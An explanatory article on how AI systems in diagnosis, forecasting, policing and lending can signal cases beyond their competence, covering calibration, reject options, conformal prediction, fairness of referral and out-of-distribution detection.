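# Using AI in medical diagnosis, emergency management, criminal justice and finance when it cannot tell that a case is beyond its competence

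## What a competence signal is and what happens without one

Hospitals, weather services, police forces and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who is ill, where a storm will strike, whom to arrest and who gets credit. Their systems include statistical models that turn a patient's or borrower's record into a risk score, programs that analyze scans or compare faces, forecasting models, and large language models, which answer questions in text. Most of these systems answer every case they receive, including some beyond their competence, and those answers usually look the same as any other. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and medicine have tried to build systems that flag such cases so that a person can take over.

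Sepsis alarms in hospitals show what happens without a competence signal. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the estimate is high. When independent researchers checked the model, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. When the model misses a case, the estimate stays low and no alert sounds, so the nurse sees what she would see for a patient without sepsis. Nothing shows her that this low estimate is less reliable than any other.

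This is a silent failure, a wrong output with no sign that it is less reliable than the others. The nurse lacked a competence signal, which is anything a system outputs, with or instead of an answer, that indicates whether the user can rely on it in that case. The signal can be a percentage, a range, a warning, or a refusal to answer (abstention). A percentage helps only if it has good calibration, meaning that answers given at 90% are right nine times in ten. A 4% risk of sepsis is the model's answer, not a competence signal, though the two are easy to confuse. The model can output 4% whether or not it is good at estimating the risk for a patient like this one.

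### Validated range and distribution shift

Anyone who buys such a system needs to know its validated range, meaning the kinds of cases, people and conditions on which it has performed adequately in tests. This range can be narrow. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that most studies of AI for breast screening test one algorithm at one site on images from one manufacturer's machine. A nearby clinic that uses the same algorithm for the same disease may fall outside the range because its equipment is different.

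Ranges also go out of date through distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a system is used on and the cases its developers trained and tested it on. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, built on data from intensive-care patients of 2008–2010, on patients of 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than its earlier record implied. Ward staff would not notice such a decline from one week to the next.

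Sometimes the change is quick enough for people to notice. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* leaves open whether the model had become less accurate on the new mix of patients or was correctly flagging a larger number of very sick people.

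It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes two hospitals that switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and monitoring found no shift in the data. At another hospital, monitoring did find shifts, caused by a change in how many of two other blood tests the staff ran. Good results on stored data also don't show that a system will work in live use without adjustment. Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live images differed enough that the system's threshold for flagging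 a scan needed resetting.

### Hard cases and unfamiliar cases

A competence signal should indicate when a case is hard and when it is unfamiliar. A hard case is of a familiar kind but contains too little information to settle the answer, as with a blurred scan. An unfamiliar case is of a kind that nobody tested the system on. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on models that may decline to answer back to 1970. It calls turning away hard cases ambiguity rejection and turning away unfamiliar ones novelty rejection.

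If sick and healthy patients show the same readings on everything a model measures, data from more patients won't separate them, and only a new measurement can. More data also won't fix a model that is too simple, such as one that fits a straight line to a curved relationship. It could in principle help with unfamiliar cases, which arise because no training set contains every situation, sensors break, someone has built an input to deceive the model, or conditions have changed since training. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) doubts how far this can go in practice. She compares the work to plugging a dyke with a finger, because each new sensor, and each new condition that sensor meets, needs its own large collection of examples.

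The two kinds of doubt also call for different responses. When the evidence is unclear, the user can usually gather more of it, but when a case is beyond the system's competence, the user should stop using the system for that case. A blurred scan can be repeated. If the patient is a child and the model's developers tested it only on adults, another scan won't help, and the sensible course is to set the model's reading aside and ask a paediatric radiologist. A flood forecaster whose model splits evenly between a high crest and a very high one can warn of the higher and correct the warning at the next gauge reading. If a wildfire has just stripped the hillside above the town, the model's record on that river no longer applies, and somebody has to reason from soil and slope. Police with a grainy still can look for a sharper frame, but if nobody has tested the face-matching software on pictures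 from a steep overhead camera, a sharper frame from the same camera won't help, and the match should carry no weight. A lender can ask a borderline applicant for another payslip, but someone who arrived in the country last month and has no credit record there needs a different sort of assessment. A single percentage that mixes the two kinds of doubt leaves the user unsure which response is needed.

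Hendrickx and colleagues also explain why no signal can be perfect, using h(x) for the model's answer to a case x and h\*(x) for the true answer. An ideal signal would measure the distance between the two and reject the case whenever that distance exceeded some tolerance. But h\*(x) is unknown at the moment of decision, which is why the model is needed. Every real signal therefore has to estimate the distance from something else. It may compare the input with the training data, which typically catches only unfamiliar cases. It may instead use the model's own output, which can reveal hard cases but is only as good as the confidence measure behind it. A stricter threshold also leaves more cases unanswered, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes.

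### Why the stakes differ from ordinary software

Most software failures are easy to see. If a booking page crashes, customers complain and an engineer repairs it by the evening. Errors in medical diagnosis, emergency management, criminal justice and finance are much harder to notice and correct in time. A missed tumour grows, a late evacuation order does not help, and someone wrongly held overnight cannot get that time back. The people harmed also did not choose the tool. Patients do not pick their hospital's alarm software, and loan applicants may not know that a model scored their applications, so neither can avoid a bad tool by switching providers.

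People also learn late, if at all, whether a decision was right. The British mammography study needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a court never finds out whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial. Waiting for complaints before fixing a fault is therefore a poor strategy, and a signal at the moment of decision may be the only warning that comes in time.

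### How people pass a case on

Human professionals also meet cases beyond their competence. A family doctor who doesn't recognise a rash sends the patient to a dermatologist, and that referral is a competence signal. Colleagues also get a fair idea of one another's limits by watching each other work. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that this habit misleads people about machines, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. A radiologist who can read a difficult scan can also read an easy one, but it is unsafe to assume that software that handles a difficult case can handle an easy one.

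Referral depends on the professional having doubts, though, and professionals are often overconfident. In the mammography study, the first human reader caught 44% of the cancers that came to light during the follow-up period, and the AI system caught 54% (some of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet). The figures don't include how sure those readers were. Many screening programmes have a second reader look at every mammogram, whether or not the first one had doubts, and this raises the number of cancers found.

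Researchers who studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid also found organisations that build the check into how they work, instead of trusting each member to know when to ask. They called organisations that run dangerous technology and still avoid accidents high-reliability organisations. According to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), such organisations study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They consider several explanations of an event, have a small group watching the whole operation at all times, and practise improvising. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work. In a crisis, authority moves to whoever has the expertise to solve the problem, whatever their rank, according to *Can AI be made trustworthy?*, a report on one of Dietterich's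 talks by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

An AI system can help send each problem to the right person only if its output shows where its own expertise ends. Dietterich therefore wants systems to model their own abilities and those of their operators. In his talk, he gave current systems an A for situational awareness, a B for detecting anomalies, and failing grades for explaining anomalies and improvising, though these grades are one expert's impressions. He also proposes that the AI system monitor the human team for over-confidence and complacency and stop operations when it finds them. This would be difficult for current systems, which cannot yet report their own limits.

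Dietterich's more useful point is that the same software can be acceptable in one organisation and dangerous in another. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events, found 234 people with outstanding warrants, and got 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alerts in ten were wrong. Dietterich thinks a force could manage that if staff checked every alert before anyone acted. If the software were in the body camera of an officer facing someone who may be armed, there would be no time to check. The comparison with high-reliability organisations is weaker for a lender that decides online in seconds, because those organisations have trained crews on watch and the lender may have nobody in that role.

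### DARPA's attempt to build the signal

The demand for systems that state how well they would perform in given conditions came largely from the military. In January 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML). DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the aim with a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times in such conditions. The other is 99% accurate but has done so fewer than 100 times. If the second car's record is close to 99 right out of 100, its true accuracy could be as low as about 94.5% because of sampling error. That is still better than the first car, so the rider should take the second, provided that the rain that night resembles the rain in the record.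 The rider can't tell whether it does from either the accuracy figures or the number of trials.

Four companies won contracts worth a total of $20.9 million. The plan was three years of research followed by a year of demonstrations on military platforms, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. BAE Systems, one of the four, delivered its first software in July 2020. The software estimated which conditions affect a system's performance and which strategy the system is using, and predicted a competency score (Aviation Today, 2020).

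Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report BAE's results from a simulated self-driving car. An image-recognition network judged the distance to obstacles, and the car had to manoeuvre if one was within 8 metres. They generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, darkness and other conditions, and trained the network on half of them. A second program learned to sort the images by the conditions that determined how well the network performed. It also grouped the network's internal activity into "strategies", so that a strategy normally seen in sunshine would stand out if it appeared in the dark.

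The program scored over 95% at identifying the conditions that mattered and 90% at predicting which strategy the network would use. It also forecast how well the network would perform, which is what a driver would care about. Those forecasts scored 99% when the program could use its full, complicated description of the conditions, but 80% when it was limited to a high-level summary of a few combinations of conditions. The signal was therefore weaker in the form that a person could take in at a glance.

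The bigger reservations are that everything took place in simulation and that Planer and Sierchio measured the network's competence on its training images. They give no result for a kind of weather missing from those images. Darkness was hard for the network, but the training images included it. They describe how the program could suggest an alternative when the network was likely to fail, but don't report how many collisions this would have prevented.

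Related work at the University of Colorado dealt more directly with unfamiliar cases. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online experiment in which people steered a robot through a grid or let it steer itself. When they received a report beforehand on how well the robot was likely to do, they relied on it more in line with its actual ability and performed better. But such a report can become outdated as conditions change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), which DARPA helped fund, describes a simulated robot carrying supplies after a disaster, across ground with craters and sensor-clogging dust. Before setting out, the robot ran simulations of the trip and chose the destination with the best odds of success. On the way, it compared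 its sensor readings with the simulations' predictions and computed a surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it had just made. When the index fell below 0.05, the robot recalculated its odds.

Over 100 attempts in each condition, recalculating made no difference as long as the map was right. When the obstacles moved partway through, the robot that recalculated made significantly more deliveries than the one that kept its original estimate. The test was forgiving, though, because the robot's internal model matched its world in every respect except where the obstacles were, which would rarely be true in a disaster. Israelsen and colleagues list five things a full self-assessment should cover: the likely outcome, the quality of the planning, the validity of the model and data, the fit with what the user wants, and past experience. They show how to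 compute the first two but leave the other three for future work, including the validity of the model, which would reveal an unfamiliar case.

DARPA's CAML programme funded work on AI systems that would report their own limits. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a page from the Pentagon's testing office, described the programme in the present tense in March 2023. DARPA's *CAML* now says that the programme is complete, but gives no closing date or results. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a call for research proposals, stated that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". It sought mathematics that would let outsiders predict a system's results on untested problems, in the simplest case to within 5%. That work is scheduled to run until early 2028.

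The signal is one link in a chain, whoever supplies it. The system receives an input, such as a scan, storm data, a photo of a face or a loan application, and returns an output, with or without a signal of how far to rely on it. A person reads what the system returns and may follow the output despite contrary evidence (automation bias) or dismiss a sound warning. A decision follows, and if it is wrong, the developer, the deployer or the person who acted on the output has to answer for it. For the patient with sepsis, both the output and the signal failed, and the last person in the chain was her nurse.

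## How confidence scores are made, tested and used to refer cases to people

The easiest competence signal to obtain is a number that a classifier already computes. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph of a mole, a neural network first produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number. Suppose it scores "harmless mole" at 4, "melanoma" at 1 and "anything else" at 0. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. "Harmless mole" gets 94%, and the other two classes share the remaining 6%. The network answers with the most probable class, and that class's probability, here 94%, is its confidence score. A clinic can then choose a threshold, let the software answer when its confidence is above it, and refer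 all other cases to a dermatologist.

Softmax makes the numbers add up to 100% whatever the raw scores were, so a score of 94% does not guarantee that the network is right in 94% of cases with that score. Somebody has to check how often it is right, using cases with known answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. To see how far a real classifier falls short, they sort test cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

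ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total number of cases, acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf is the average confidence in the bin. Suppose a classifier gives 600 cases a confidence of 95% and gets 540 of them right (90%). It gives another 400 cases a confidence of 70% and gets 240 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

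Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4 and 10 percentage points, and one image classifier reached 16.5. Most of the error came from overconfidence. Training rewards a network for putting a high probability on the correct class, so even after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score by raising its confidence.

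A low ECE doesn't show that a particular threshold is safe. With the 15 equal-width bins that Guo and colleagues used, the top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%. Overconfidence at 99% and underconfidence at 95% can cancel out inside that bin, so a clinic that lets software answer only above 98% could be relying on overconfident answers despite a low ECE.

Calibration also doesn't show how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. This is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Medical papers also report a different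 AUROC, for how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and gives every case a confidence of 90%, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. If another classifier is right 70% of the time and gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98%, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a user who believed the percentages would expect 13 errors in 1,000 cases and get 300.

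A milder case appears in real data. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, trained classifiers to tell malignant from non-malignant skin lesions and compared several ways of computing confidence. Two methods had almost the same AUROC (0.885 and 0.889), but their ECEs were 5.7 and 1.3 points. A clinic could use either method to rank cases from most to least doubtful, but only the better calibrated one gives a percentage it could use to weigh the consequences of a decision.

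### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given the cost of a mistake and the cost of a referral. Suppose a missed diagnosis costs 50 units and a human review costs 1, and the software has found a scan clear with confidence p. Accepting that answer has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p), which is less than the cost of a review only when p is above 98%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general rule that the classifier should refer a case when its highest probability is at or below 1 − c, where c is the cost of a referral as a fraction of the cost of an error (here 1/50).

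Suppose the software marks 1,000 scans as clear with 99% confidence, each missed disease costs 50 and each review costs 1. If the score is right, ten of the scans hide a disease. Accepting all the answers then costs 500, while reviewing every scan costs 1,000, so applying Chow's rule correctly leaves the scans to the software. If the true accuracy is 90%, the software misses 100 diagnoses, at a cost of 5,000. Applying the rule still leaves the scans to the software, because the rule uses only the score.

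Small errors in the score often do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 98.5% or 99.9% if both are above the threshold. An error matters when the score and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides, as a score of 99% and a true accuracy of 90% could. Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to get in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers found that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class.

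The example also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 95% of these scans right and each mistake also costs 50, reviewing 1,000 scans costs 3,500 instead of 1,000, and the threshold drops from 98% to 93%. A hospital would therefore need to know how accurate its reviewers are on referred cases. They may be less accurate on these than on ordinary cases, because the software refers the difficult ones.

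That accuracy can also depend on the mix of cases that the software sends to people. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth, using only images that an algorithm had declined to classify. People whose set consisted mostly of one type did worse on that type than people with a balanced set. This is probably because a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgement, although that explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. Sorting galaxies needs no expertise, so radiologists might behave differently.

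### Error against coverage

Many organisations can't put a figure on the harm of a missed diagnosis, but they know how many cases their staff can review. They can use a curve of error rate against coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself. To draw it, a tester removes test cases in order, starting with the least confident, and plots the error rate among those that remain. The better the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, the faster the error rate falls. If every case has the same score, the system can only refer cases at random, and the curve stays flat.

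In the skin study, the best method had an error rate of 7.4% when it answered every case, and 2.5% on the rest when it referred the most doubtful 20% to a clinician. On a test set of 5,920 images, that is about 440 errors, 320 of them among the referred images. No clinician looked at those images, so the study doesn't show how many of the 320 errors a clinician would have corrected.

Referring uncertain cases to clinicians still misses some of the worst errors. Koole and colleagues graded each image by how many of the competing methods got it wrong. Uncertainty rose with difficulty but fell for the images that nearly every method got wrong. The networks were confidently wrong about those images, so no choice of threshold would send them to a clinician. Nearly all the images that the networks most confidently called harmless contained a measuring mark that a clinician had placed beside the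 lesion. Clinicians measure lesions that they think worth watching, so it would be dangerous for a network to treat the mark as a sign of safety. The researchers noticed this pattern by eye and did not measure its effect.

The curve can also improve for unhelpful reasons. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test on images of the gut in which accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when the software answered only the quarter of cases it was most confident about. Most of that gain came from recognising normal images. The software still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter.

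*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* examines software that outlines liver tumours. The first fifth of referrals clearly improved the results, but so did simply removing the scans on which the software had drawn nothing. Confidence scores added a benefit over this simple check only beyond the first fifth. A deployer should compare any competence signal with a similarly crude check before paying for it.

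### Recalibration and ensembles

Recalibration uses labelled cases that a trained classifier did not train on to correct its confidence percentages without changing its answers. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number T before the softmax step. With T = 2, the scores for the mole become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 94% to 74%, while the answer remains "harmless mole". The developer chooses the T that maximises the probability the classifier assigns to the known answers in the labelled set. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the image classifier's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

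The method never changes accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration on new cases. It also relies on those cases resembling the labelled ones, and the next section covers what happens when they don't. With only two classes, dividing by T keeps all cases in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC and the curve of error against coverage don't change. A hospital that recalibrates can set its 98% threshold more accurately, but it will catch exactly as many errors as before at any given number of referrals.

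An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. Each network assesses a new case, and the ensemble reports their average probability and a measure of how much they disagree. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, so the case may be unfamiliar. If all the networks give a probability of 60%, the case is more likely to be hard than unfamiliar.

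In the skin study, an ensemble of five networks had an ECE of 1.3 points, against 3.5 for a single ordinary network, and was slightly more accurate. The five networks were barely better than the one at picking out errors, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.881. This fits research cited in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025), in which more elaborate methods did not consistently beat the plain confidence of one network. Ensembles come with no guarantee, and networks that learned from the same images can all agree on the same wrong answer.

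### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, or a range when the output is a quantity. It needs a trained model, labelled cases that the model did not train on, and a target for how often the set should contain the correct answer, such as 90%. For each labelled case, the method computes a score for how poorly the model's output fitted the truth, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct class. With 99 labelled cases and a 90% target, it sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its limit. The set for a new patient includes every diagnosis whose score is within the limit.

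If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her misfit is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and 90 of those ranks are within the limit. The set therefore contains the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but "containment rate" is clearer, because coverage also means the share of cases a system answers.

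With only two classes, the guarantee may be of little use, because a set that contains both "benign" and "malignant" tells the doctor nothing new. Mehrtens and colleagues show that a system can meet a 90% target by giving one correct answer in 80% of cases, one wrong answer in 10%, and both answers in the remaining 10%. It can also meet the target by giving both answers in 90% of cases and one wrong answer in the rest, in which case every single-answer set is wrong. They therefore advise against treating single-answer sets as the reliable ones. When the aim is to choose which cases to answer, they recommend a confidence threshold that has been tested for accuracy.

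The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the sets can fall far short of it for a subgroup. They give an invented example in which 95% of a clinic's patients are white and 5% are Black. The sets contain the right answer for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the Black patients, and the clinic still meets its 90% target. In their experiment on seven kinds of skin lesion, the sets contained the correct diagnosis more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that, in a large set of hospital records, coverage for several clinically important groups fell below a 90% target.

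In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortfalls in forecasts of Alzheimer's progression. A standard conformal method fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of the 68 combinations of patient group, forecasting model and target they tested. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for groups at high clinical or genetic risk. It averaged zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although there was a gap of about 5 points for people aged 80 and over. With a 90% target, the predicted ranges contained the true result for 83% of visits by the patients with the most severe dementia. Forecast errors vary more widely for these patients, so a limit that suits the whole population is too tight for them, and more data would not loosen it.

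Small groups have too few cases for the obvious remedy, which is to calibrate each group separately. With finite ranges, a group with n calibration cases can reach a containment rate of at most n/(n + 1), so a 95% target needs at least 19 cases. For people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate calibration gave a rate of 58%, compared with 96% for the population-wide ranges. Zhong and colleagues got 93% by pooling calibration cases from several rounds of the experiment, with ranges about a third wider than the population-wide ones. These percentages are based on only 45 patient visits.

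### Who gets referred

A confidence threshold that lowers the average error can leave some groups worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. When a model that compared sentences answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the worst results and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When a model identified hair colour, abstaining more often lowered accuracy for the worst group. This happened because the models relied on shortcuts in the data. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet.

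Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) found the same effect between races and sexes in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. They trained models to predict whether people had a high income. When one model could abstain on the least certain 20% of cases, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But the rate at which it labelled high earners as low earners fell only for white men. It rose for the other groups, and the gap between white men and Black women reached 40 percentage points. A version that also referred predictions that looked discriminatory cut the widest gap to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%. The pattern was the same but weaker in data about reoffending.

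These figures cover errors among people who got an answer. It is less settled whether poorly represented groups are also referred more often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most on the smallest subgroups because the model has few examples of them. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical British lender. Applicants from groups with limited credit records are sent to manual review more often, wait longer, and get decisions that depend on the loan officer. The paper argues that this could count as unlawful discrimination, and that showing the prediction with a warning would be easier to defend than withholding it. It gives no data on whether the warning leads to better decisions.

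Software can refer some diseases much more often than others. In chest X-rays where only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, Pesenti and colleagues found that software set to refer 10% of all cases referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. That may be fine if a radiologist reads them promptly. Referral helps patients when the reviewer is better than the software but harms them when it mostly adds delay.

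Other results don't fit a simple pattern. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that software predicting pupils' answers to mathematics questions abstained about equally often for each gender. It abstained 15–18% of the time for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. In the skin study, the networks' uncertainty was lower for darker skin, so a threshold would have referred those patients less often, and perhaps too rarely. The uncertainty was low because the test images included almost no cancers on the darkest skin.

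Using one threshold for everybody can produce different error rates across groups, even when a model ranks each group's patients equally well. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in how well any of them separated sick patients from healthy ones. But at a shared threshold, the rate of false alarms differed by race in 88 of them, even after the researchers adjusted for hospital, age and X-ray angle. They studied thresholds for diagnosis, but a threshold for referral could also produce unequal error rates. Standard fairness tests in medical imaging would not reveal this because, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), they leave out referral.

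Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave conformal sets to human decision-makers and found that the sets could widen the differences in outcome between groups. Equalising the containment rate across groups widened these differences further, while equalising the size of the sets worked better. A firm could also abuse abstention by citing uncertainty as its reason for turning away people it would rather not serve (*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, 2025).

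## Why the scores fail on cases unlike the training data

Every method in the previous section uses labelled cases to set or check a score, so the checks only cover cases of the same kind. A model with one input shows what can go wrong outside them. Suppose a hospital's model reads a single blood marker, scaled so that x = 0 is the boundary between healthy and ill, and nearly all the patients in the training data had readings between −3 and 3. The model's confidence that a patient is ill is the logistic function of 2x:

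confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

At x = 2, where there were many training patients, the confidence is 98%. At x = 10 it is above 99.9999%, although no training patient had a reading anywhere near 10 and a faulty analyser could have produced it. The formula uses only the distance from the boundary at 0, not the distance from the training patients, so a more extreme reading on the "ill" side gets a higher confidence. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would still leave the confidence at x = 10 at 99.995%.

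*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common type of neural network almost always becomes more confident as inputs move far from the training data. These networks divide the possible inputs into regions, and within each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the input. An input that keeps moving away from the data in one direction eventually stays in a single region. From there, the gap between the highest score and the others almost always keeps growing, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot grow forever for images, because their pixel values have a bounded range.

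Some methods lower a network's confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to do this with little effect on ordinary test error. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability overtakes the others as the input moves away from the data. These methods don't help with a chest X-ray that shows a disease missing from the training data, because it looks much like the training images.

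### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data, whether they are near or far. The simplest detectors use output scores, and flag a case when the top softmax probability is low. Others use the network's features, which are the numbers in its next-to-last layer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case's features lie from the centre of the nearest class:

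d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features for case x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how the features of training cases vary around their class averages. A difference from the class average therefore counts for more in a direction where training cases vary little. A third family, density models, estimates how probable an input would be among the training data and flags improbable inputs.

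To test a detector, researchers usually treat one collection of images as familiar and another as unfamiliar. They set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With output scores, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed on average. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a newer test that takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. Most of them also passed with every conventionally trained model, even when using the best of 21 detectors.

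Results depend heavily on what the testers count as unfamiliar. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies models trained on a single kind of image. One detector let through only 1% of images of other kinds but 81% of images of the same kind from new classes. By analogy, a detector for chest X-rays might reject a photograph of a dog but accept an X-ray showing a disease it was not trained on. The paper describes detecting new classes within the same kind of image as a largely unsolved problem.

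*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that methods designed for ordinary photographs often failed to carry over to medical images. Detectors that used the model's internal features did consistently better than those that used only its outputs.

The tests can also be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, for a detector tested on scanned documents. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been part of the training data, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. With memos removed from training, the same detector scored 0.911. Anyone buying a detector therefore needs to know which cases the test used as unfamiliar ones, and whether they were in the model's training data.

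### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better thresholds won't fix these failures. Output scores show whether a model is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and feature distances show whether an input produces unusual features. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different population. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses feature distances, scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs that contain several objects get low confidence, and output scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

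They also estimated how well any detector could perform using a given network's features. To do this, they trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, though a more complicated classifier might reduce it a little. Real detectors did worse because they had no way to identify which features to use. Choosing the best features for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

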